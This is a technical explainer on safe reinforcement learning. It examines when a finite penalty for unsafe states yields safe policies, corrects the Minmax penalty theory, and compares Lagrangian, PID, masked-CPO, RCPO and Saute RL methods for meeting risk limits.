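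The theorem also does not extend to cases where the designer tolerates some risk. In a counterexample from the same paper, the agent can wait and receive no reward, or move to a failure state, where it receives a reward of 1 and incurs the penalty a step later. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on discounted risk allows the agent to choose failure with a probability of at most 0.1. The best policy within this limit chooses failure with a probability of exactly 0.1. With the penalty in place of the limit, the best policy always chooses failure if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of choosing failure gives the same return, so the agent has no incentive to settle on 0.1.

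Massiani and colleagues consider only deterministic outcomes, but they expect the result to extend to random ones if the viability kernel is replaced by the stricter set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever disturbance occurs. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to produce a worse policy than the best one available under a limit on risk. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this stricter definition of the kernel. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser one, which requires the agent to stay safe only with high probability and for a limited time.

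Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it doesn't work as written. They call an action irrecoverable if the probability of eventual harm is at least p under every policy, and assume that harm then follows within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty can satisfy their inequality only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they also note that q cannot exceed p, so no penalty does. The underlying problem is that two actions can have almost the same risk and fall on opposite sides of p. The Minmax penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues handles random outcomes differently.

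### Why the smallest sufficient penalty is still preferable

A very large penalty can discourage exploration and make the values hard to compute accurately, so Massiani and colleagues advise against using one, even though in theory it would work when the designer cannot calculate the threshold. On the lava grid, the two routes differ in return by only 4. If a network also has to represent a value of −1,000, a 1 per cent error in that value is 10, which is larger than the difference between the routes.

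*CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalty weights can make policy updates noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, higher values led to fewer violations during training but slower gains in reward. A designer who cares mainly about accidents during training may therefore accept a penalty well above the threshold.

Whether a finite penalty is enough also depends on its form. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. The square of a small violation is tiny, so the violation remains worthwhile at any finite weight. A fixed penalty for failure avoids this problem because even the briefest visit to an unsafe state incurs the full penalty.

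### Agents rewarded for acting randomly

Many current algorithms, including the widely used soft actor-critic, reward the agent for varying its choices. At each step, they add α times the policy's *entropy* to the reward, where α is a *temperature* set by the designer. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It is ln 4, or about 1.39, for four equally likely actions and ln 3, or about 1.10, for three.

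The best policy for such an agent gives every action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value including future entropy and α is the temperature. Suppose a step into lava is worth 10 less than the best move. At a temperature of 1, the agent is about 22,000 times less likely to choose it than the best move, but at a temperature of 5 it is only about 7 times less likely. No finite penalty reduces the probability to zero, so the original theorem fails.

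*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee. For any small probability δ, there is a finite penalty above which the policy gives each action that leaves the kernel a probability of at most δ. This limit applies to each decision, so the risk can accumulate over an episode. If one such action is available at each of 1,000 steps and δ is 0.001, the agent can still have a 63 per cent chance of leaving the kernel at some point.

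The second guarantee is more useful once training is over. Above a finite penalty, the agent is completely safe if it always takes its most probable action, which is often how people use a trained policy. The penalty must increase with the temperature, because at a high enough temperature the reward for randomness outweighs any fixed penalty. In the proof, the sufficient penalty grows linearly with the temperature. Reducing δ raises it comparatively little, since each tenfold reduction adds only a fixed amount at a given temperature.

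Rewarding randomness can also make the agent keep its distance from danger. A cell beside a cliff has three safe moves instead of four, so a safe policy can only earn a smaller entropy bonus there. On a small cliff grid, higher temperatures moved the most probable route away from the edge but made it longer.

The researchers then tested whether this extra distance helps when something disturbs the agent's actions. They trained a pendulum to lean towards an angle that it could not safely hold, with a penalty of 90 for falling past the horizontal. They trained it without disturbance, then added random noise to the agent's most probable action in the tests. With noise of up to half the maximum torque, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 stayed safe in 16 per cent of episodes, compared with 96 per cent at 0.2 and 100 per cent at 0.5. The safer agents stood more upright and earned less task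 reward.

The results for a simulated one-legged hopping robot were less consistent. With noise of up to half the maximum action, the share of safe episodes rose from 31 per cent at a temperature of 0.1 to 92 per cent at 0.8. But at a temperature of 1, it was only 89 per cent even without noise, and some agents trained at high temperatures had learned to stand still. The theorem does not cover resistance to noise, which Massiani and colleagues present as an experimental finding that still needs a formal explanation.

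## How large a penalty must be when chance plays a part

On slippery ground, a random slip can carry the agent into lava whatever it chooses to do, so no penalty can reduce the risk to zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore aim for the lowest possible risk. They call a policy *safe* if no other policy has a smaller probability of ending in an unsafe state, whichever state the agent starts from. Even a policy that leads into lava 40 per cent of the time counts as safe if every alternative is at least as risky.

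Their method, ROSARL (short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), applies when unsafe states end the episode and the agent does not discount later rewards. They consider only policies that are certain to end the episode eventually, in a goal or in an unsafe state, so the agent cannot stay safe by waiting forever. The penalty is a negative number that replaces the entire reward for entering an unsafe state, and a larger penalty means a more negative number.

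### The largest gain and the smallest added risk

Chance weakens a penalty because the agent doesn't always incur it. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 more in task reward but raises the probability of ending in lava by 0.1. A penalty of p lowers the agent's average return by 0.1p, so p must exceed 50 to make the shortcut a bad choice. If the shortcut raises the probability by only 0.01, p must exceed 500. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain in task reward divided by the added risk. To cover every case, Nangue Tasse and colleagues divide the largest possible gain by the smallest possible added risk.

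The largest gain depends on how long an episode can last. The *diameter* D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. If each step earns between R_MIN and R_MAX, one policy can earn at most (R_MAX − R_MIN)D more than another. This bound assumes that the range includes zero, since some episodes end before D steps.

The smallest added risk comes from the *controllability* C, which measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For any two policies, take the state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of different policies:

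C = min over π₁ ≠ π₂ of max over s of |P_s(safe end under π₁) − P_s(safe end under π₂)|

If C is 0, at least two policies carry exactly the same risk from every state. For any C above 0, the *Minmax penalty* is:

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) D/C}

The 2023 paper claims that the best policy is safe if the reward for entering unsafe states is below this number, and unsafe if the reward is above it. The first claim holds once the definition of C is corrected, but the second is false.

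### A chain of four states

In the paper's example, the start state s0 lies between an unsafe state s1 and an intermediate state s2, which leads to the goal s3.

```
s1 (unsafe)  <--  s0 (start)  -->  s2  -->  s3 (goal)
```

Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. At s0, action a1 leads to s2 and action a2 leads to s1, but with probability p the agent ends up in the other of these two states. At s2, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent at s2.

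When p = 0, the agent reaches the goal in two moves for a return of −2, so the reward for entering s1 must be below −2 to make a1 the best choice. The formula also gives −2, with R_MIN = −1, D = 2, C = 1 and R_MAX = 0. R_MAX is 0 because the agent receives 0 once the episode is over. If a designer set R_MIN and R_MAX using only the rewards for moves, which are all −1, the formula would give −1 and the agent would go straight to the unsafe state.

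As p rises towards 0.5, the two actions become more alike. Action a1 avoids s1 with probability 1 − p, and a2 does so with probability p, so C is 1 − 2p. The diameter stays at 2 because the agent waits longer at s2 but gets there less often. The Minmax penalty is therefore −2/(1 − 2p).

The agent's choice at s0 only changes how likely it is to enter s1 rather than s2. Moving to s2 gives a reward of −1, and getting from there to the goal adds −1/(1 − p) on average. The best policy is therefore safe whenever the reward for entering s1 is below the actual threshold of −1 − 1/(1 − p).

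| Chance of the opposite effect (p) | Controllability (C) | Minmax penalty | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.5 | −2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −10 | −2.67 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | −20 | −2.82 |

The formula's value grows without limit as p approaches 0.5, while the actual threshold never passes −3. The two differ because a2's advantage in task reward shrinks at the same rate as its extra risk.

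This balance does not hold for every reward. Suppose the reward for a2 is 0 when it takes the agent to s2 by accident, which keeps all rewards between −1 and 0. The size of the threshold then rises from 2.82 to about 7.3 at p = 0.45, and it is about 27 at p = 0.49. A penalty that has to work for any task reward must therefore grow as the agent's control decreases, although less than the formula suggests.

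Above p = 0.5, the actions swap roles and long waits at s2 become the main problem. At p = 0.9, the agent needs ten moves on average to leave s2, which makes s1 an attractive way out. For this value of p, the Minmax penalty is −12.5 and the actual threshold is −11.

### Policies that are equally safe

The definition of controllability fails on most grids. On the lava grid from the first section, the agent can begin its detour by moving up or by moving right and then up. Two policies that differ only in this first move both avoid lava, so the difference in risk is zero from every state. C is then zero, and the formula is undefined.

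Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this on the chain by counting only two "relevant" policies, since both actions at s2 have the same effect. That exception does not cover the grid, where moving up and moving right have different effects. Their statement that a deterministic task has C = 1 is also false under the definition as written.

A narrower definition solves the problem by comparing each unsafe policy only with a safest one and ignoring policies that are equally safe. This is enough because the proof only needs to rule out unsafe policies. The narrower definition also avoids pairs in which each policy is safer than the other from some states. C is then 1 on a deterministic grid, because each policy either certainly reaches lava from a given state or certainly doesn't.

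On slippery ground, the repaired C can still be very small. If one careless move in a far corner adds 0.001 to the risk, C is at most 0.001, and the Minmax penalty is at least 1,000 times the reward range times the diameter, D. C and D are also hard to calculate because they depend on every possible policy. If lava ends the episode, the agent can move from 12 cells in the small grid, with four actions in each. That gives about 17 million policies, counting only those that always take the same action in a given cell.

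### When a smaller penalty is enough

To test the second claim, suppose the move into the goal earns +10 in the chain with certain outcomes. R_MAX is now 10, so the Minmax penalty is (−1 − 10) × 2 = −22. But the safe route returns −1 + 10 = 9, and entering s1 returns −1 even if the designer adds no penalty. The best policy is already safe, and it remains safe for any reward below 9 at s1.

The claim fails on the original chain too. At p = 0.25, a reward of −3 for entering s1 is above the Minmax penalty of −4, but the best policy is still the safe one, because the average return is −2.5 for a1 and about −2.83 for a2. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found in their own calculations that when p was close to 0.5, a penalty based only on controllability was enough for safety, although it was smaller than the Minmax penalty. At p = 0.4, for example, the controllability penalty is −5 and the Minmax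 penalty is −10. They described this result as perhaps unexpected, but it contradicts their theorem.

The formula can give a larger penalty than necessary because it assumes the worst case for both the gain and the added risk, and an environment may contain neither. On the lava grid, where lava ends the episode, the longest route to the goal visits all 12 cells, so D is 12. With the usual rewards, which run from −1 to 49 per move, the Minmax penalty is −600, but no penalty is needed because the reward for reaching the goal is enough. If the goal has no reward, the formula gives −12, while the actual threshold is −7.

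In a 2024 workshop poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues correct the theory. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe regardless of the task rewards, and use D and C only to bound that penalty from both sides. They also state that calculating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Their practical algorithm aims for the more negative of the two bounds.

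The formula therefore gives a sufficient penalty, as do the bounds for deterministic environments in the previous section. A designer who can calculate it gets a guarantee about the best policy, but cannot conclude that an agent with a smaller penalty will behave unsafely.

### Learning the penalty during training

Since C and D are impractical to calculate, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty from its own value function. They replace D × R_MIN and D × R_MAX, the totals for D steps at the lowest and highest rewards, with V_MIN and V_MAX, the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. They treat C as 1.

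The algorithm runs alongside any reinforcement learning method that learns a value function. It begins with all four records, R_MIN, R_MAX, V_MIN and V_MAX, at zero. At every time step it does the following:

1. The agent acts in state s and observes the next state and the reward r.
2. R_MIN becomes r if r is lower, and R_MAX becomes r if r is higher.
3. V_MIN becomes the lowest of its old value, R_MIN and the agent's current estimate V(s).
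4. V_MAX becomes the highest of its old value, R_MAX and V(s).
5. The penalty becomes min(R_MIN, V_MIN − V_MAX).
6. If the next state is unsafe, the algorithm replaces r with the penalty.
7. The agent updates its policy and value function using r, or the penalty if step 6 replaced it.

In step 5, V_MIN − V_MAX is always the smaller of the two numbers, because V_MIN is never above R_MIN and V_MAX is never below zero. The penalty is therefore the lowest estimated value minus the highest. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the method in this form and notes that it adds no settings for the designer to tune. The designer still has to specify which states are unsafe.

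The estimated penalty can be far from the one the formula gives. In the chain with a goal worth +10, V_MAX rises to 10 and V_MIN falls to −1, so the estimated penalty is −11, while the formula gives −22. Both are more than large enough there. But V_MIN describes the worst state under the policies the agent has tried, and a competent agent's worst state can be much better than D steps at the lowest reward. The theorem about the formula therefore gives no guarantee for the algorithm.

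### Feedback between the penalty and the values

The records can only move outwards, so the penalty can grow during training but never shrink. A larger penalty also lowers the value of states near danger, which can lower V_MIN and increase the penalty again.

On the original chain, where outcomes are certain, this process stops too early. Q-learning stores an estimated return for each action in each state and values a state by its best action. Suppose all estimates start at zero, as in the lava grid experiments. The first move has a reward of −1, so V_MIN and the penalty for s1 both become −1. Entering s1 is then worth −1, so the value of s0 never falls below −1. Neither does the value of s2, because the goal is one move away. The penalty therefore stays at −1, although it has to be below −2, and the agent learns to enter the unsafe state every time.

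If the agent's values also account for its occasional random moves, the penalty slowly approaches −2. Even at −2, the two routes are equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the safe one. A reward for reaching the goal solves the problem in this chain because it makes the safe route more attractive and raises V_MAX.

In other cases the penalty can keep growing. Suppose the highest value is 10 and the agent keeps returning to a state from which it enters an unsafe state with probability q and otherwise earns nothing more. If this state has the lowest value, that value approaches q times the current penalty, and the next penalty is that value minus 10. With q = 0.5 the penalty settles at −20, and with q = 0.9 at −100. For a doomed state, where q = 1, it never settles, but grows by another 10 each time the value catches up with it, until the agent stops visiting the state.

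Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider some of this growth useful. They argue that in a random environment, the penalty increases slowly with each accidental visit to an unsafe state, which makes up for treating C as 1. The feedback does respond to risk, as the calculation with q shows. However, the increase depends on how likely failure is from the worst state the agent visits, whereas C measures how much risk the agent's choices can remove. An agent may therefore raise the penalty because of accidents that no policy could prevent.

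Errors in a neural network's estimates also make the final size of the penalty partly a matter of luck. If a network briefly estimates a value of −50 early in training, V_MIN stays at −50 permanently, even after the estimate has improved. Such errors can help when the penalty would otherwise be too small, as on the chain.

### The slippery lava grid

The first experiment used the slippery lava grid from the first section, with a slip probability of 0.25 and a wall that the agent had to walk around. The agent trained with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 70 runs. They compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to 5 and found that the learned penalty gave a good balance between a low failure rate and fast learning.

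They then repeated the experiment with slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent learned larger penalties on more slippery ground, as the theory predicts. The failure rate rose too, which was unavoidable because the agent started beside the lava. According to the 2024 poster, the slip probability also determined whether the agent learned a short or a long route to the goal.

All the learned penalties were between 1 and 3 in size, much smaller than the formula would give. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.1, so if an episode can last ten steps on average, the Minmax penalty is at least 10 in size. The experiment is therefore evidence that the learning rule works on this grid, but it doesn't show that the rule estimates the formula's value or that the formula is exact.

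### Safety Gym with episodes that end at the first hazard

For a harder test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. In their version, PointGoal1-Hard, touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and a new goal appears each time the robot reaches one. The robot earns reward for reaching goals and for moving towards them.

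Nangue Tasse and colleagues added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy through small, controlled updates. They compared this version, TRPO-Minmax, with ordinary TRPO and two algorithms that keep a separate cost under a limit, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. According to the paper, each result is an average over 10 runs, but the instructions for the published code list only three random seeds for the experiments.

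TRPO-Minmax had a much lower failure rate than the other three algorithms, which all earned similar returns and failed relatively often. Their episodes were short, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that these algorithms had learned to collect reward quickly on risky routes. TRPO-Minmax still reached goals, but its returns were lower. The researchers attribute this to the robot steering around hazards, which loses it reward for moving towards the goal.

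The new termination rule affects the comparison. In the original task, a robot that touches a hazard keeps driving and adds to its cost. Under the new rule, the total cost cannot exceed 1, so the usual cost limit of 25 would permit a crash in every episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues sensibly set the limit to 0, which worked best among the values they tried. But the modified task was designed around their assumption that unsafe states end the episode, so the result may not carry over to the original task.

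The main comparison also lacks a TRPO agent with a larger fixed penalty. Ordinary TRPO received only −1 for a collision, which may have been too small a penalty. If a fixed penalty of 10 or 50 produced the same failure rate as TRPO-Minmax, the algorithm would usefully save the designer a search for the right penalty, but it would not produce safer agents than that fixed penalty does.

In a third task, Pillar, the robot had to drive around one large hazard. The researchers tested three probabilities of a random action replacing the robot's choice and averaged the results over five runs. The failure rate and the return differed little across the three noise levels. The researchers acknowledge that the hazard layout is simple, and a robot with plenty of room can stay far enough away that occasional random actions are harmless.

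The poster lists Safety Gym among the cases where the theory's assumptions do not hold. One reason is that the theory covers only policies that are certain to reach a goal or an unsafe state, whereas a robot in Safety Gym can stay safe by not moving until the time limit ends the episode.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) is another baseline of interest, alongside those from 2023. It reserves part of each policy update for reducing cost and uses the rest to improve the reward. In experiments on Safety-Gymnasium where the aim was to have almost no violations, it achieved the best balance of safety and task performance among the methods compared.

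### Degrees of harm and the price of lower risk

Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that their approach applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, so it doesn't cover a robot that scratches a wall and drives on. They hope to extend the theory to such cases. They also treat all unsafe states as equally bad, even though breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and they note that the resulting policies are very risk-averse.

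They suggest multiplying the Minmax penalty by a weight that reflects how serious each harm is. A smaller weight should then let the agent pass closer to a minor hazard, but only if the Minmax penalty is close to the actual threshold. In the chain with a goal worth +10, halving the penalty from −22 to −11 changes nothing, because the best policy is already safe without a penalty.

The definition of a safe policy puts any reduction in risk ahead of any amount of task reward. If a detour of 1,000 steps lowers the probability of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, the safe policy takes it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues make the same ordering explicit in *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MaxSafe, first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome and then maximises return among the safest policies. It learns which actions to rule out in each state,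 and they prove that this learning converges, so the guarantee does not depend on finding a large enough penalty. This ordering suits a designer who considers every accident unacceptable, but one who can tolerate a small, known risk needs a different method.

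## Adjusting the penalty during training to meet a risk limit

A company that runs delivery robots might accept losing one robot per thousand trips if the alternative is a fleet that barely moves. Its designers want the best task performance within a stated risk limit. Even with that limit set, the reward for an unsafe state can determine which policy is chosen.

### Three routes that all meet the limit

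Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021), in *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, show this on a grid where every move earns −1 and some tiles may end the episode in an unsafe state. Their limit is very loose and allows failure in up to 90 per cent of episodes. Three routes satisfy it, and the researchers want the agent to take the shortest. If x is the reward for entering the unsafe state, the routes have these expected returns:

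| Route | Chance of failure | Return | x = 0 | x = −10 | x = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.1 | −3.8 + 0.1x | −3.8 | −4.8 | −13.8 |
| Riskiest | 0.875 | −3 + 0.875x | −3 | −11.75 | −90.5 |
| Detour | 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The shortest route scores higher than the detour when −3.8 + 0.1x is above −8, that is, when x is above −42. It scores higher than the riskiest route when x is below about −1.03. Outside this range the agent learns the wrong route, although it never breaks the limit. At x = 0 it learns the riskiest route, because failing early avoids the negative rewards for further moves. At x = −100 it learns the detour, as it would with a Minmax penalty, which is designed to minimize risk.

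A stricter limit only partly solves the problem. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent, x is 0 and the agent may choose among the routes at random. Its best policy takes the riskiest route about 13 per cent of the time and the shortest route otherwise, which uses the whole risk allowance. To choose x well, the designer would need to know the routes' returns and risks in advance.

### Masking the unsafe reward

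The remedy from Van Havermaet and colleagues extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO searches policies close to the current one for the policy with the highest estimated return whose predicted cost is within the limit. It uses simple approximations to make this search fast. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that lowers the cost. It then shortens the step if necessary until the constraints hold on the sampled data. Approximation errors can still let a policy exceed the limit.

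CPO counts every reward towards the return, including x. Even when x is zero, it influences the agent, because zero is better than the −1 for an ordinary move. The masked version leaves the failing move out when it estimates how good an action was. It also predicts the reward for each future step separately and corrects each prediction using only episodes that lasted that long, so an episode that fails at step 10 doesn't affect the prediction for step 20. The agent therefore values a route by what it would earn if nothing went wrong, and only the risk limit restrains how much risk it takes.

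The researchers compared the two versions on simulated navigation tasks with dangerous areas, using 10 random seeds. In the first task, x was −500 and the limit allowed failure in up to 80 per cent of episodes, which both agents met. The CPO agent mostly avoided the dangerous areas and failed less often, but it took longer routes. When the researchers switched off the danger and sampled 1,000 trips, the masked agent earned more reward. With x = −5000, the CPO agent avoided all risk and the masked agent's performance stayed the same.

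In a second task, with x = 0 and a limit of 90 per cent, the CPO agent learned to fail as often as possible, whereas the masked agent took shorter routes and failed much less. The masked agent also collected larger rewards in completed episodes of a foraging task with x = −500.

These limits are far looser than most real applications would permit. The researchers chose them because the methods differ most at these limits. Masking also puts no penalty on failure while the agent's risk is below the limit. On the three-route grid, a masked agent takes a 10 per cent chance of failure to save a few moves. A designer who would tolerate that risk but prefer to avoid it can express that preference only by tightening the limit.

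### A weight that follows the measured cost

Most methods for meeting a limit adjust the penalty instead. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit. The *constrained problem* is:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The *Lagrangian* combines the two quantities, using a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and L then equals the return. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

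Training imitates this contest by alternating between the two sides. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent can use any ordinary algorithm with the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of a step. The multiplier then moves in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step of size η gives:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

With a limit d of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size η of 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.15. If the cost later falls to 20, the multiplier drops by 0.05 at each update. The designer still has to choose d and η.

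### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, built this rule into actor-critic algorithms, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates values. Their method, RCPO, repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts and records the reward r and the cost c at each step.
2. The critic learns values from the penalised reward r − λc.
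3. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.
4. The algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates λ.

The critic learns fastest and the multiplier changes slowest, so the agent has time to adapt to each penalty before the next one arrives.

Steps 2 and 4 can use different versions of the cost. A critic learns through the Bellman equation, which works for a discounted sum of costs but not for every limit a designer might want, such as one on a robot's average torque. RCPO therefore trains the critic on the discounted sum as a guide and updates λ using the limit the designer set.

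Tessler and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy within the limit if every policy at a local minimum of the guiding cost is within the limit. This assumption can be reasonable. For example, a robot that applies no torque satisfies both versions of the cost. The proof does not establish that the final policy earns the highest return possible within the limit.

The first two experiments with RCPO used a grid in which a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and shorter paths pass more of them. One experiment limited crashes to 1 per cent and the other to 50 per cent. In both, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a version that updated the policy from complete episodes without a critic.

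In the second test, six simulated robots had to move while keeping average torque below 25 per cent to protect their motors. The researchers compared RCPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives the results for a weight of 0.1.

| Robot | Torque, fixed weight | Reward, fixed weight | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24% | 72.7 |
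| Walker2d | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26% | 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.87% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1012.2 | 15.2% | 1031.5 |

The same fixed weight was too small for Swimmer and Humanoid and so large for HalfCheetah that the robot earned no reward. This is good evidence that a weight chosen for one robot may not suit another. The evidence that RCPO meets the limit is weaker, because three of its six results are slightly above 25 per cent. Tessler and colleagues call such results "near feasible", but they also write that only results at or below the threshold are valid.

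On Walker2d, an agent with no penalty used 24.6 per cent torque and earned a reward of 3,364, almost six times as much as RCPO. The nonzero fixed penalty weights also differed from one another by factors of at least a thousand, so an ordinary hand search might have found a better weight between them.

*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR Blogposts) reproduced the HalfCheetah experiment and also produced a robot that walked within the limit. The multiplier had to learn faster than the policy, which violates an assumption of the convergence proof. The method may therefore work under conditions the proof doesn't cover, but this was only one task. RCPO is still in use. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies it and updates the multiplier every four episodes.

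### Why the cost overshoots

The multiplier rule adds up past violations. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The high penalty then makes the agent too cautious. After λ has fallen far enough for the agent to take risks again, the cost can exceed the limit before λ rises enough to bring it back down.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The ordinary rule is an *integral* controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. They added a *proportional* term, which responds to the current error, and a *derivative* term, which responds to a rising cost. If Δ is the current cost minus the limit, the new rule is:

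λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

I is the running sum of Δ, and the algorithm never lets I fall below zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values are settings. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary multiplier rule.

Suppose the limit is 25, K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.02, with no derivative term. For the same sequence of costs, the two rules give these multipliers:

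| Measured cost | Integral term only | With the proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The proportional term responds strongly to the first violation and eases off before the cost falls back to the limit. The derivative term can act even earlier. If the cost jumps from 10 to 20 while the running sum is zero, the ordinary multiplier stays at zero, but the full rule with K_D = 0.05 gives a multiplier of 0.4.

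The researchers saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments with the ordinary rule. They tested the proportional term on four tasks covering all three robots, averaging four runs per setting. The term reduced total violations during training for all but the highest values of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The derivative term removed the overshoot in the example they show, a task with the Doggo robot.

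If a designer makes all task rewards ten times larger, the right penalty multiplier also grows tenfold, and the old settings take much longer to reach it. Reward scale therefore affects violations during training, so Tessler and colleagues' description of RCPO as unaffected by reward scale can hold only for the policy it eventually reaches. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost's contribution to each policy update to match the reward's. On one task, learning was then nearly identical for rewards at a tenth, one and ten times their usual size.

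*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions, even after considerable tuning. On a Car task, the PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). The PID rule can clearly damp oscillations, but how much safety it adds seems to depend on the task and the underlying algorithm.

### Can a fixed penalty replace the limit?

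A good value for λ found during training fails as an ordinary fixed penalty when the best policy has to mix its actions, as in the counterexample from Massiani and colleagues. Suppose a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the average cost must not exceed 0.3. The best policy takes the risky action 30 per cent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.3.

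With a fixed penalty λ, the risky action is worth 1 − λ and the safe one 0. The agent always takes the risk if λ is below 1, never does if λ is above 1, and is indifferent if λ equals 1. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 0.3 whatever the agent does. This is the best achievable return, but the multiplier doesn't determine which policy achieves it.

The conclusion changes for agents rewarded for acting randomly. Such an agent takes the risky action with odds of e^((1 − λ)/α), where λ is the penalty and α is the temperature. At α = 0.1, a fixed penalty of about 1.085 makes the agent take the risky action exactly 30 per cent of the time. The penalty has to be accurate, though, because the agent takes that action half the time at a penalty of 1.0 and only about 12 per cent of the time at 1.2.

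*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural example. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The solution is to choose each permitted move with probability one half. No fixed weighting of the three places makes this the only optimal policy. If the weights are equal, every policy earns the same reward, and if one region has a higher weight than everywhere else, the agent stays there.

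### Updating the multiplier after training

The ordinary multiplier rule produces the right average in the two-action example, but only while it keeps running. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.07 after each risky action and falls by 0.03 after each safe one. Once λ is near 1, the agent switches between the two actions and takes the risky one three times in ten. Whenever training stops, the final policy either always takes the risk or never does.

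Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multiplier, λ, after training. They add λ to the agent's state, so the policy chooses actions based on both the agent's situation and the current penalty. The agent trains with many values of λ. In use, the program measures the cost over a fixed number of steps and updates λ, and the policy then chooses actions using the new value.

They prove that the long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one, and that the average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B is the largest difference between a single step's score and the required level. In the two-action example B is 0.7, so with η = 0.1 the reward shortfall is at most 0.0245. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by some margin and that the agent has learned the best policy for every λ.

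The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. The published algorithm starts with λ = 0, so in the two-action example the agent takes the risk 15 times in a row before its first safe action. This does no lasting harm if the cost is motor wear, but it is unacceptable if the cost is a collision. Starting with a high λ would make the agent cautious at first. The program has to keep measuring the cost after deployment.

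*Saute RL* adds the agent's remaining cost allowance to the state. Each cost reduces the allowance, and once it is negative the agent receives a large penalty instead of the task reward. This enforces the limit in every episode, whereas a limit of 25 on the average cost would allow one episode in ten to have a cost of 250 if the other nine had none. On the Car task, the average cost was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero.

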